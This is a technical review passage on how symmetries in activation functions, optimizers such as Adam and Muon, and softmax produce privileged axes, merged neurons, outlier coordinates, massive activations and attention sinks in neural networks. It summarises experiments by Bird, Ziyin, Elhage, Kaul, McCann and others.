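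For elementwise tanh, the same argument covers only reorderings and sign flips. These symmetries allow clusters to align with the axes but don't require it, so clusters may also lie along the diagonals between the axes or in no particular direction.

Bird offers a mechanism that could produce this alignment. During training, backpropagation through elementwise tanh multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by the slope of tanh at that neuron. At (2, 0.5), the slopes are 0.07 and 0.79, so a gradient of (1, 1) becomes (0.07, 0.79), which points almost along the second axis. With the isotropic function, the result depends only on the gradient and the activation vector, and rotating both rotates the result in the same way. This explains how the axes influence training, but not where clusters will form.

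### Looking for clusters with a spotlight

An earlier paper, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025), introduced a way to detect alignment. The method sweeps a cone, like a rotating spotlight, through the plane containing two privileged directions. At each angle, it records the share of activation vectors inside the cone, which in the main test extended 26 degrees to each side. The share rises and falls as the cone turns if the vectors cluster around the privileged directions, and stays constant if they are evenly spread.

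To separate the effect of the activation function from that of the neurons, Bird designed functions that apply tanh along directions other than the neurons' axes. In one case, Bird trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on MNIST digits. It had 24 hidden neurons but 48 privileged directions. Before training, the cone contained few vectors at any angle. After training, the share of vectors in the cone rose and fell with the angle, following the privileged directions. In some planes it peaked at around 90% of the dataset, while in many others it stayed near zero.

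As a control, Bird used a network with 10 neurons whose activation function had 20 privileged directions. The regular rise and fall appeared when Bird swept the cone between those 20 directions, but not between random directions or the neurons' own axes, where there was only one small peak. Activity therefore aligns with neurons because the activation function is applied to each neuron separately.

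Bird also interpreted some of the directions. In a network trained on CIFAR images, ships and aeroplanes lay towards one end of a privileged direction, and frogs, horses and trucks towards the other. Bird interprets this direction as a detector of sky and water. These examples are weaker evidence than the alignment itself, because Bird selected the directions by hand and calls the interpretations subjective.

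### Turning alignment on and off

The spotlight experiments did not include a function without privileged directions, so they couldn't show whether clusters would form without such directions. Bird's later study made this comparison. For each pair of axes, its method selects the activation vectors with at least 75% of their length in the plane of those axes. It then plots their coordinates on the two axes and overlays the plots for all pairs. Unlike the spotlight, these plots show each vector's length as well as its direction.

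Bird trained autoencoders on CIFAR images with either elementwise or isotropic tanh and kept everything else the same. Several choices were meant to keep other preferred directions out of the network:

- The networks reconstructed images instead of classifying them, because a classifier has one output per category and this could itself favour certain axes.
- The starting weights were Gaussian, and there was no normalization or weight penalty.
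- The optimizer was gradient descent with momentum. Some other optimizers scale each weight's update separately and can create preferred axes, a possible cause of the outlier coordinates in transformers.
- The main measurements came from a layer before the first activation function. Elementwise tanh confines its outputs to a cube, which could make them look aligned, but it could affect this layer only through training.

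With elementwise tanh, most activations formed narrow beams, usually along the axes and sometimes along diagonals. With isotropic tanh, they usually spread out smoothly. Some deeper isotropic networks formed clusters, but not along the axes, which is consistent with the rotation argument. Because both kinds of network were given the same images, the data can't explain the difference.

In the 18-neuron networks, the number of plotted points rose during training from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with elementwise tanh but stayed near 2,000 with isotropic tanh. Bird concludes that the great majority of activations were aligned. The count doesn't prove this. One image can appear in up to 17 planes, so about 12,000 images could account for all 200,000 points.

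Tanh flattens out for large inputs, which might cause clusters for reasons unrelated to symmetry. Bird therefore repeated the test with Leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. It never flattens out, and its only symmetry of this kind is reordering. Bird also built an isotropic version and versions that respect sign flips.

| Activation function | Equivariant to | Typical pattern in the first hidden layer |
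|---|---|---|
| Elementwise tanh | Reordering, sign flips | Beams along axes, sometimes diagonals |
| Leaky ReLU | Reordering | Two opposite beams along one diagonal |
| Leaky ReLU with sign flips | Reordering, sign flips | Mostly beams along axes |
| Isotropic tanh or Leaky ReLU | All rotations and reflections | Smooth, no consistent alignment |

The third row is the best evidence for Bird's hypothesis. Adding sign flips to Leaky ReLU made its clusters look more like those of tanh, which has the same symmetries, than like those of ordinary Leaky ReLU. One of these versions changes only a vector's length, by an amount that depends on its largest coordinate, yet it produced strong alignment. A function can therefore create a privileged basis without acting on each neuron separately.

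The explanation for ordinary Leaky ReLU is less secure. Bird links Leaky ReLU's two beams to the direction in which all coordinates are equal, since this is the only line that every reordering of the coordinates leaves in place. But with 18 neurons, a vector in that direction has only a third of its length in any one of the planes, so the method would leave it out. The plotted vectors lie at least 29 degrees away from that direction, so they could at most be the edge of a cluster around it.

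The method can also show alignment where none exists. The planes intersect along the axes, so a chance concentration near one axis appears in many planes. Bird found such patterns, though faint, even in random data with no preferred direction. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can also produce apparent diagonal clusters in an untrained network, but standardizing the pixel values largely removed these. The strong beams appeared with and without standardization, and grew during training only with the non-isotropic functions.

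### Is alignment harmful?

Forcing varied images into a few narrow beams could discard information. In Bird's tests on standardized CIFAR images, isotropic tanh gave a lower reconstruction error than elementwise tanh at every width and depth. It also did better on standardized MNIST, except in the widest and deepest network. Results for unstandardized images were mixed, and elementwise tanh had the lowest error in one configuration. Isotropic Leaky ReLU did better than ordinary Leaky ReLU in all cases.

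Bird calls these results preliminary, and they don't show that the clusters caused the higher error. Isotropic functions preserve the direction of every activation vector, which may help reconstruction whether or not clusters form.

The evidence on alignment is limited. It comes from experiments by one author, Bird, who used networks with at most 32 neurons per hidden layer and judged the patterns by eye from plots. Some networks with 12 neurons had fewer activations near the axes than isotropic networks did, so elementwise functions do not always attract activations to the axes.

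Research on vision suggests that alignment can be useful. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 convolutional networks to classify CIFAR-10 images. They also trained half of the networks to match the axes of a reference network in one layer, and the other half to differ from them. The matching networks classified more accurately for every layer tested, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that privileged axes help networks perform well when the activation function breaks rotational symmetry. However, their summary reports no networks trained only to classify, so the gap may partly arise because pushing a network away from a good solution makes it less accurate.

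These findings are compatible with Bird's because Srivastava and colleagues compared networks with the same kind of activation function, while Bird changed the function. Aligned activations may be best for a network with an elementwise function, even if a network with another function would work better without them.

### What a nonlinearity allows

Larger networks provide a separate test of the link between activation functions and neurons. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, define the intertwiner group of an activation function σ as the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

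σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

The condition σ(gz) = gσ(z) extends to cases where the matrices before and after the activation function differ, so that σ(Az) = Bσ(z). For example, if σ squares each coordinate, multiplying the input by −3 multiplies the output by 9. The next layer's weights can undo B. The invertible matrices A that satisfy this condition for some B form a group. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, this group contains only reorderings of the coordinates, while for ReLU it also contains positive rescalings.

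Godfrey and colleagues prove that ReLU's group determines the axes. If every matrix in the group maps a finite set of directions into itself, the set can contain only directions along the axes, positive or negative. It can't contain (1, 1), for example, because rescaling the first coordinate gives (2, 1), (3, 1) and infinitely many others. *Isotropic tanh*, by contrast, commutes with all rotations, so its group doesn't map any finite set of directions into itself in a layer with more than one neuron.

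The theory was tested on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The input to one activation layer was transformed, everything before that layer was frozen, and the later layers were retrained. The network recovered much more of its accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation, as expected if later weights can undo only the first kind of change. *Relative Representations* (2024) uses the same groups to explain why networks trained from different starting weights develop similar representations.

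Their most relevant experiment counted the units in a layer that match a concept people can name. In a ResNet-50, mixing the neurons with a rotation reduced this number, so individual neurons were easier to interpret than combinations of them. Rotation did not reduce it in a ResNet-50 modified to remove the activation function at the end of each block, or in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that also has no activation function there. These results agree with Bird's account and extend it to networks of practical size, although the experiment measured how interpretable directions are, not how many activations lie along them.

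When a network's activation function is isotropic, the choice of which directions count as neurons is arbitrary. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) uses this freedom to simplify networks. Any weight matrix W can be written as RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are rotations, possibly combined with reflections, and Λ is zero except on its diagonal. Because isotropic functions commute with R and Q, the neighbouring layers can absorb both matrices. The remaining matrix, Λ, connects each neuron to only one neuron in the next layer. The network's outputs don't change, apart from rounding, but each neuron now responds to a different mixture of features than before. Interpreting single neurons in such a network would therefore reveal little, unless something else, such as the optimizer, had aligned features with the neurons.

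### Why identical neurons stay identical

Reordering neurons also has consequences for the weights. Because swapping two neurons in a layer is a parameter symmetry, it doesn't change the loss, which measures the network's error during training. Let a and b be the two neurons' incoming and outgoing weights. Then

L(a, b) = L(b, a).

If a and b are equal, a small change to the first neuron affects the loss exactly as much as the same change to the second, so both neurons have the same gradient, get the same update and stay equal. This is the fixed-point argument applied to weights instead of inputs. The argument holds for each batch of training examples, so the random choice of batch at each step of stochastic gradient descent can't separate the neurons either.

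Sign flips can trap a single neuron in a similar way. The output of a tanh neuron, u tanh(wx), is the same if u and w both change sign. This flip leaves the weights themselves unchanged only when u = w = 0. Both gradients are zero there, so the neuron stays inactive for the rest of training.

Randomly chosen weights are practically never equal, so the argument matters only if training makes the weights of different neurons converge. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) gives two reasons why this can happen.

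One factor that favours merging is weight decay, a common penalty equal to a constant γ times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose two neurons have corresponding weights of 3 and 1. The squares of these weights add up to 10. If both weights become 2, the squares add up to only 8, so the penalty is lower.

The loss may favour keeping the neurons different. Let s be the distance from the merged state. Swapping the neurons changes s to −s without changing the loss, so the loss can't contain a term proportional to s. Near the merged state, it changes by about −cs², where c measures how much the training data reward a difference. Weight decay adds γs², for a total of

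(γ − c)s².

If γ is larger than c, the neurons converge until they are identical. Without the symmetry, the loss would usually contain a term proportional to s. This term outweighs s² when s is small, so weight decay would reduce the difference between the neurons but not remove it. Exact merging at a finite level of weight decay is therefore a specific sign of the symmetry.

The other reason neurons merge is noise from small batches. Suppose successive batches multiply the distance between two neurons by 1.5 and 0.6 in turn. Every two steps multiply the distance by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the neurons merge even though the average factor, 1.05, is greater than 1. Ziyin shows that a high learning rate, which makes each step larger, can have this effect even without weight decay. In two simple models, Ziyin observed the predicted collapse and found that it disappeared when the symmetry was removed.

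### Lost capacity and ignored features

A layer of 100 neurons in which 30 are identical can compute only what a layer of 71 could. In *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) prove more generally that a network that starts in a symmetric state trains exactly like one with fewer parameters.

They also show that such a network ignores some features. If the weights stay close to their starting values, the network behaves like a linear model with one feature per weight. Each feature measures how a small change to its weight would affect the output. Moving two merged neurons in opposite directions has no first-order effect on the output for any input, so the network can't use features that depend on the difference between the two neurons, even if those features would help with the task.

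To test this, Ziyin and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, starting with some hidden neurons identical. Training remained trapped with both stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Networks that started with more identical neurons ended with higher training loss.

Merging can also be useful, because a simpler network may generalize better. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that networks settle into a degree of symmetry that matches the complexity of the task. In one experiment, a network started with nearly identical neurons and learned to imitate another network. Its loss fell rapidly when neurons separated and levelled off between these separations. This supports a link between separation and learning, but not the title's broader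 claim, which the paper presents as a hypothesis.

Isotropic functions may not prevent collapse. Reflecting an isotropic layer in any direction leaves its function unchanged, so Ziyin's theorem applies to every direction, not only to pairs of neurons. Strong weight decay should then remove all activity along some directions, leaving a layer that uses fewer dimensions than it has neurons. Bird's experiments used no weight decay, so they do not test this prediction.

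### Removing the symmetry with syre

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang propose a method called syre, short for "symmetry removal". Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. Syre instead pulls each weight towards its own small random number, which stays fixed during training. If w are the weights and r the random numbers, the training objective is

L(w) + γ‖w − r‖².

Training now pushes two identical neurons in different directions, so they separate. Swapping neurons still leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it now changes the training objective. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the method removes every reflection symmetry from the objective with probability 1, as long as there are countably many. Users don't need to know what the symmetries are. For continuous families of symmetries, such as rotations, the theory also requires the strength of weight decay to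 vary slightly between weights, although the main experiments did not use this variation.

With syre, the MNIST networks reached a similar loss however many neurons were identical at the start. Ziyin and colleagues also ran a test on self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by giving similar outputs to altered versions of the same picture. Practitioners usually discard the last layer after training because an earlier one gives a better representation. Ziyin and colleagues suspected that a rotation symmetry of the last layer was partly responsible. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and then trained a linear classifier on each layer's output.

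| Training | Nearly unused directions (%) | Accuracy from earlier layer (%) | Accuracy from last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 46.8 | 22.2 |
| Syre, random numbers of scale 0.1 | 0 | 46.8 | 31.7 |
| Syre, random numbers of scale 0.01 | 0 | 46.2 | 32.5 |

Syre eliminated the unused directions and raised the last layer's accuracy by about 10 points, or about 42% of the original gap between the layers. This is close to the half that Ziyin and colleagues attribute to symmetry. Most of the gap remained after the collapse was eliminated, so the last layer must have other weaknesses.

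Syre also helped when networks learned one task after another. Ziyin and colleagues trained a convolutional network on ten versions of MNIST, each with the pixels in a different order. With ordinary training, its activations used fewer and fewer dimensions and its test accuracy fell, while with syre both stayed about the same. They found a similar benefit for a simulated four-legged robot walking on ground whose friction kept changing, where syre did better than weight decay alone.

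In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, however, syre did not significantly change a ResNet-18's accuracy as long as the random numbers were small. Either few neurons had merged in this network, or it had enough capacity that merging did not lower its accuracy.

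## Outlier coordinates in transformers: a symmetry that training breaks

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each token has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to. In trained models, a few of this vector's coordinates are many times larger than the rest. This is unexpected because no activation function acts on the coordinates directly, so the axes should have no special meaning, as in Bird's isotropic networks.

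### Rotating the residual stream

Let x be one token's residual stream, with d coordinates. A layer reads it by computing Ax, where A is a weight matrix. From this it computes some vector h, and it writes the result back by adding Bh to x, where B is another weight matrix. Now take any rotation R, whose reverse is Rᵀ, and change the model as follows:

- Replace every reading matrix A with ARᵀ.
- Replace every writing matrix B with RB, including the matrix that turns tokens into their first vectors.

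The stream now starts as Rx instead of x. The layer computes ARᵀRx = Ax, as before, so h is the same. It then adds RBh to Rx, which gives R(x + Bh), the rotated version of the original sum. The same happens in every layer. The final matrix, which converts the stream into scores for the next token, is also multiplied on the right by Rᵀ. This cancels the rotation, so the model's output doesn't change. Rotating the stream is therefore a parameter symmetry.

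Transformers also normalize the stream before each read. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation doesn't change. It then usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. We can merge these scales into A, so they don't limit the symmetry of the finished model, although they can matter during training. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal.

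If the starting weights are Gaussian and the optimizer has no preferred axes, the symmetry implies that no coordinate should stand out. A feature would lie in a random direction and contribute about 1/√d of its length to a typical coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 100 would change a typical coordinate by about 2.8.

### Measuring the failure

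*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that the prediction fails in a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. The paper defines an outlier as a coordinate whose absolute value exceeds 6 anywhere in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 outliers.

Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, a standard measure of how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers. For the coordinates xᵢ of one token's vector, with average μ, it is

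kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (mean of (xᵢ − μ)²)².

A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Some papers subtract this value and report excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian.

A residual stream without preferred axes should also have a kurtosis of 3, the value for a Gaussian. A random direction is usually picked by drawing each coordinate independently from a Gaussian and then rescaling the vector, so the coordinates of a feature in a random direction look like Gaussian samples. The stream is a sum of such features, and a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian.

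Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers. If 1,279 coordinates come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and the last one equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74. It can reveal preferred axes but cannot rule them out, because features aligned with the axes could happen to have Gaussian values.

Elhage and colleagues measured kurtosis far above 3 across the model's layers. When they randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. The extreme values were therefore specific to the model's coordinate axes.

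### Normalization and rounding

Elhage and colleagues first suspected that LayerNorm caused the outliers, because it is the only step in the model's computation that depends on the axes. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale for the whole vector and so treats all directions alike. The new model performed just as well, but its outliers were as extreme or slightly more so.

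Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a large number to a small one can erase the small one's last digits. A network might avoid this by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the trained model's weights as described above. If the model relied on its axes for precision, its predictions should have become worse, but the loss changed by far less than it differs between training runs.

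Rounding could still affect the gradients during training. They therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. One model used the same rotation for all layers, and the other used a separate rotation for each read and write. Both learned as well as the original model, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

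The model with the shared rotation still had outliers. When the rotation before each read converted the stream into the axes used by the layers' weights, the activations had extreme values much like those of the original model. With independent rotations, only slight traces remained, mostly in early layers. Outliers thus form along the axes in which the weights are stored, and they become large only when many layers share those axes.

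The optimizer also uses those axes. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the optimizer, Adam, was the cause, but said they had not proved it.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent moves the weights w against the gradient g by a step of size η, so w becomes w − ηg. If we rotate the weights to Rw, the gradient becomes Rg, and the update gives

Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg).

This is the same step, rotated. Momentum replaces the gradient with a running average of past gradients, which rotates in the same way. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2024) defines a rotation-equivariant optimizer by this property and proves that gradient descent with momentum is one.

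Adam updates each weight in three steps:

1. Update m, a running average of the weight's gradient.
2. Update v, a running average of the square of that gradient.
3. Move the weight by −ηm/√v.

The last two steps depend on the axes. Suppose two weights have a constant gradient of (12, 5). Then m and √v are both (12, 5), so Adam moves both weights by −η. Its path is at 45 degrees to the first axis, while the gradient is at 23 degrees. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (13, 0), Adam moves only the first weight and follows the gradient. Adam therefore takes a different path when the same problem is written in different coordinates.

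Dividing by √v also amplifies weak but consistent gradients. A gradient that is always 0.001 produces as large a step as one that is always 10. So a slight, steady advantage for one coordinate can have a large effect on the weights that write to it.

Adam keeps part of the symmetry. It applies the same rule to every weight, so, like elementwise tanh, it is still equivariant to reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Every coordinate is therefore equally likely to become an outlier, and the outlier coordinates should differ between training runs.

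McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found this in Pythia-410m, an open language model trained several times with different random seeds. The three largest coordinates were numbers 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in a third. In the run that McClendon and colleagues followed over time, the final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

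### Changing the optimizer

The most direct test is to train the same model with and without Adam. In a 12-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so this comparison takes a lot of compute for larger models.

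In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on a 130-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient of each weight matrix by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. This keeps Adam's adaptive steps but no longer ties them to the model's axes. All models in the table used RMSNorm with a single scale and a modified softmax that lets attention weights add up to less than one. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

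| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (no running average of gradients) | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others, while OrthoAdam needed no extra steps. The low kurtosis of the OrthoAdam models shows that adaptive step sizes do not create outliers unless the optimizer computes them along the model's own axes.

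However, OrthoAdam worked only alongside the other changes. Kurtosis rose to 380.9 when RMSNorm had a separate scale for each coordinate, and to 188.4 with LayerNorm. The symmetry argument can explain this, because separate scales also let training treat the axes differently. In the earlier test, removing LayerNorm's preferred axes had no effect, but Adam's remained, so the test shows only that LayerNorm is not the sole cause.

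The role of softmax is harder to explain. Kaul and colleagues changed the softmax and the optimizer separately and measured the first token apart from the rest. These are the results for a longer training run of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2:

| Changes | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Modified softmax | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
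| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 |

OrthoAdam removed most of the outliers from later tokens but few from the first one, which usually serves as an attention sink. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention to the first token and outlier coordinates have separate causes, but their results don't fully support this. In a model with the Llama 2 architecture, OrthoAdam alone barely changed the kurtosis of any token, while the two changes together reduced it to 4.2 for the first token and 6.9 for the others.

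Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the attention scores, so softmax can't be a source of preferred axes. If OrthoAdam had removed the last such source, kurtosis should have been near 3 with either version of softmax. Some other source must therefore have remained in these models, and the experiments don't identify it.

### A large model without outliers

Outliers interfere with quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Four bits can represent only 16 levels. If these levels are evenly spaced from −1,000 to 1,000, they are about 133 apart, and all values near 1 are rounded to the same level.

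*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can avoid outliers at a realistic scale. Its 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model. After 4-bit quantization, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while a model trained with Adam averaged 26.5. The method added only 2% overhead to training.

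They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. The gradient matrix G has a singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the same decomposition Bird applied to weight matrices. Muon makes the diagonal entries of S roughly equal, so its step is close to −ηUVᵀ. If a rotation of the residual stream turns G into RG, the step becomes −ηRUVᵀ, which is the original step rotated, so Muon preserves the symmetry that Adam breaks.

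Park and colleagues also used RMSNorm with a single scale and added a learned matrix that spreads out the activations produced by the token embeddings. Their result shows that large language models don't need outliers to work, but not how much of the improvement came from Muon.

A symmetric optimizer can't be expected to remove outliers that a model already has, because it treats all directions alike and so has no tendency to undo an existing alignment. Consistent with this, *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) reports that large outliers remained in an image encoder trained first with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and then with Muon. The paper also reports more severe outliers in encoders with more extensive training, although the three encoders it compares differ in other ways too.

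Adam's dependence on the axes also helps training. When Zhang and colleagues ran Adam in a randomly rotated space that mixed the weights of all layers, training slowed by 16% for a GPT-2 model and by 96% for a vision transformer, but hardly at all for a ResNet-50. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron did not hurt training. Rotations computed from the gradients made it faster, so the standard axes are not the best ones available to Adam.

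### Side effect or function?

The most extreme outliers, called massive activations, are values in a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream that are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. They usually occur at the first token and barely depend on the text. Researchers disagree on whether massive activations are a side effect of training or serve a function. Chavan and colleagues consider outliers an artifact of AdamW. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes massive activations as fixed but important biases and connects them to a network's resistance to manipulated inputs.

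*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested one version of the side-effect explanation. The residual stream holds both intermediate results and the accumulating final answer. If massive activations result from this double role, they should disappear from a model that keeps the two separate. Vemula built a model with two streams, a workspace for intermediate results that layers can overwrite and an answer stream that they can only add to. By the end of training, the model's predictions came from the answer stream alone.

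The table shows the results for models with 290 million parameters. Outlier size is the average magnitude of the largest coordinate divided by that of the median coordinate. First-token concentration is the leading coordinate's magnitude at the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens.

| Model and stream | Outlier size | First-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 28.3 | 1.01 |
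| With normalized attention queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Two streams, workspace | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Two streams, answer | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Two streams, answer, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The answer stream also developed an outlier, smaller than the standard model's but more concentrated on the first token. A penalty on writing to the answer stream increased the concentration further. Vemula concludes that the model needs this feature and rebuilds it wherever it reads out its answer.

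The design allows a simpler explanation. Each layer adds a transformed copy of the workspace to the answer stream, and at the start of training the transformation leaves the copy unchanged. An outlier in the workspace would therefore carry over to the same coordinate of the answer stream, and both outliers did appear in coordinate 22. Normalizing queries and keys reduced the outlier without clearly hurting performance, which also weakens the case that the model needs it. All the models used the same optimizer, so the experiment doesn't test whether Adam is responsible. Vemula trained each design once and notes that massive activations are most extreme in much larger models.

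Another question is why later layers do not cancel such large values. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) studied four language models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters and found that layers write to massive coordinates about as readily as to others but give them little weight when reading. In the layers where this effect was strongest, the matrices that compute attention values gave massive coordinates 28% to 43% of the average squared weight. The reduction is marked, but the paper's term for it, "read-blindness", suggests a stronger one.

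Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained a model whose attention values could not ignore any coordinate. The massive activations were smaller but persisted, and other parts of the model ignored them more. They infer that training actively maintains this arrangement. This doesn't settle whether massive activations are useful, because a network would also benefit from ignoring a large constant it didn't need.

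McClendon and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on Adam's role. Weight decay shrinks the weights that write to a massive coordinate, so they stay large only if the gradient pushes them outward strongly enough. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradient's push was about 100 times weaker than the decay (about 0.0001 against 0.01). After Adam's division by √v, the push exceeded the decay for the massive coordinates but stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones. In a smaller model, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve it.

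McClendon and colleagues also examined the proposal that outlier coordinates serve to weaken the gradients reaching the first token. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so many gradients flow back to it during training. Normalization divides these gradients by the root mean square of the token's vector, so a long vector weakens them. When the researchers set individual large coordinates to zero, the gradient changed in proportion to one over the root mean square, whichever coordinate they removed. The effect therefore depends on the length of the whole vector, to which the largest coordinate contributed little. They conclude that outlier coordinates could serve a useful function even if they originate in the optimizer.

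Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so the first token's long vector could weaken gradients equally well if its length were spread over all coordinates. Weakening gradients would therefore explain why the vector is long, but not why a few coordinates hold most of its length. Explaining that concentration requires something that distinguishes the axes, and Adam is the best-supported candidate. A direct test would be to train a large model with ordinary softmax and a rotation-equivariant optimizer. The first token's vector should still be long, but the kurtosis of its coordinates should be near 3. The first-token results for OrthoAdam count against this prediction, unless those models had another source of preferred axes.

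### Moving a sparse autoencoder between training runs

The rotation symmetry also predicts whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) will transfer between training runs. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions meant to be interpretable. Its encoder detects which directions are present in an activation vector, and its decoder adds them up. If two runs of the same architecture learn the same features but orient them at random, an SAE trained on one run should fail on the other. Rotating the second run's activations to match the first's should make the SAE work.

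*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine runs of Pythia-70m, whose residual stream has 512 coordinates. The measure was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. When McCann applied an SAE from one run to the others without correction, average explained variance at different points in the model ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative in most layers. McCann then aligned each pair of runs with the best-fitting rotation, estimated from a single batch of activations, and explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

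The fitted rotations also had the expected size. For a rotation R, the squared distance from the identity matrix I is

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where tr(R), the sum of the diagonal entries, is close to zero for a random rotation of many coordinates. The distance should therefore be about √(2 × 512) = 32.00, and McCann measured an average of 31.99. Since a random reordering of the coordinates would give almost the same distance, this figure alone can't show whether Adam had restricted the symmetry to reorderings. McCann therefore also computed the distance from each rotation to the closest reordering. It was 29.6, no closer than chance would produce. Most of the representation thus seems to be oriented at random even in models with outliers, perhaps because the outliers occupy only a few coordinates.

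Good reconstruction is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. In a small transformer that McCann trained to process brackets, an SAE also reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same average and the same correlations between coordinates as real activations. A rotation could therefore restore reconstruction by matching these correlations, even if the individual features differed.

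A stricter test compares when each SAE feature is active. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between runs rose from at most 0.08 without the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 with it, so the rotation recovers a substantial part of the features' behaviour but far from all of it.

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each run, almost all decoder directions in the intermediate layers closely matched a direction in the other run without being rotated. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9. If the runs differed by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the best matches should be much weaker. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and stayed close to them during training, in which case the similarity would be weak evidence about the models.

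The same approach worked within a single training run. An SAE trained on one of two Pythia-70m checkpoints, from steps 3,000 and 143,000, had an explained variance of −0.86 when applied to the other. A fitted rotation raised this to 0.73, and that rotation was about half as far from the identity as those between separate runs. McCann did not test models with billions of parameters.

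## Attention sinks and high-norm tokens: the effect of softmax normalization

In many language models, the first token receives about half of all attention or more, almost regardless of what that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The usual explanation is that softmax makes attention weights always sum to one. Something similar happens in image transformers, where a few background patches get very long vectors, attract attention and degrade the model's internal map of the image.

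### A fixed total of attention

A transformer layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives each of them a score s. Softmax turns the scores into weights,

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ),

and the head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

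Softmax makes the attention weights add up to one. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the weights, because it multiplies softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of −98, −99 and −100. Lowering all of an attention head's scores therefore can't switch the head off.

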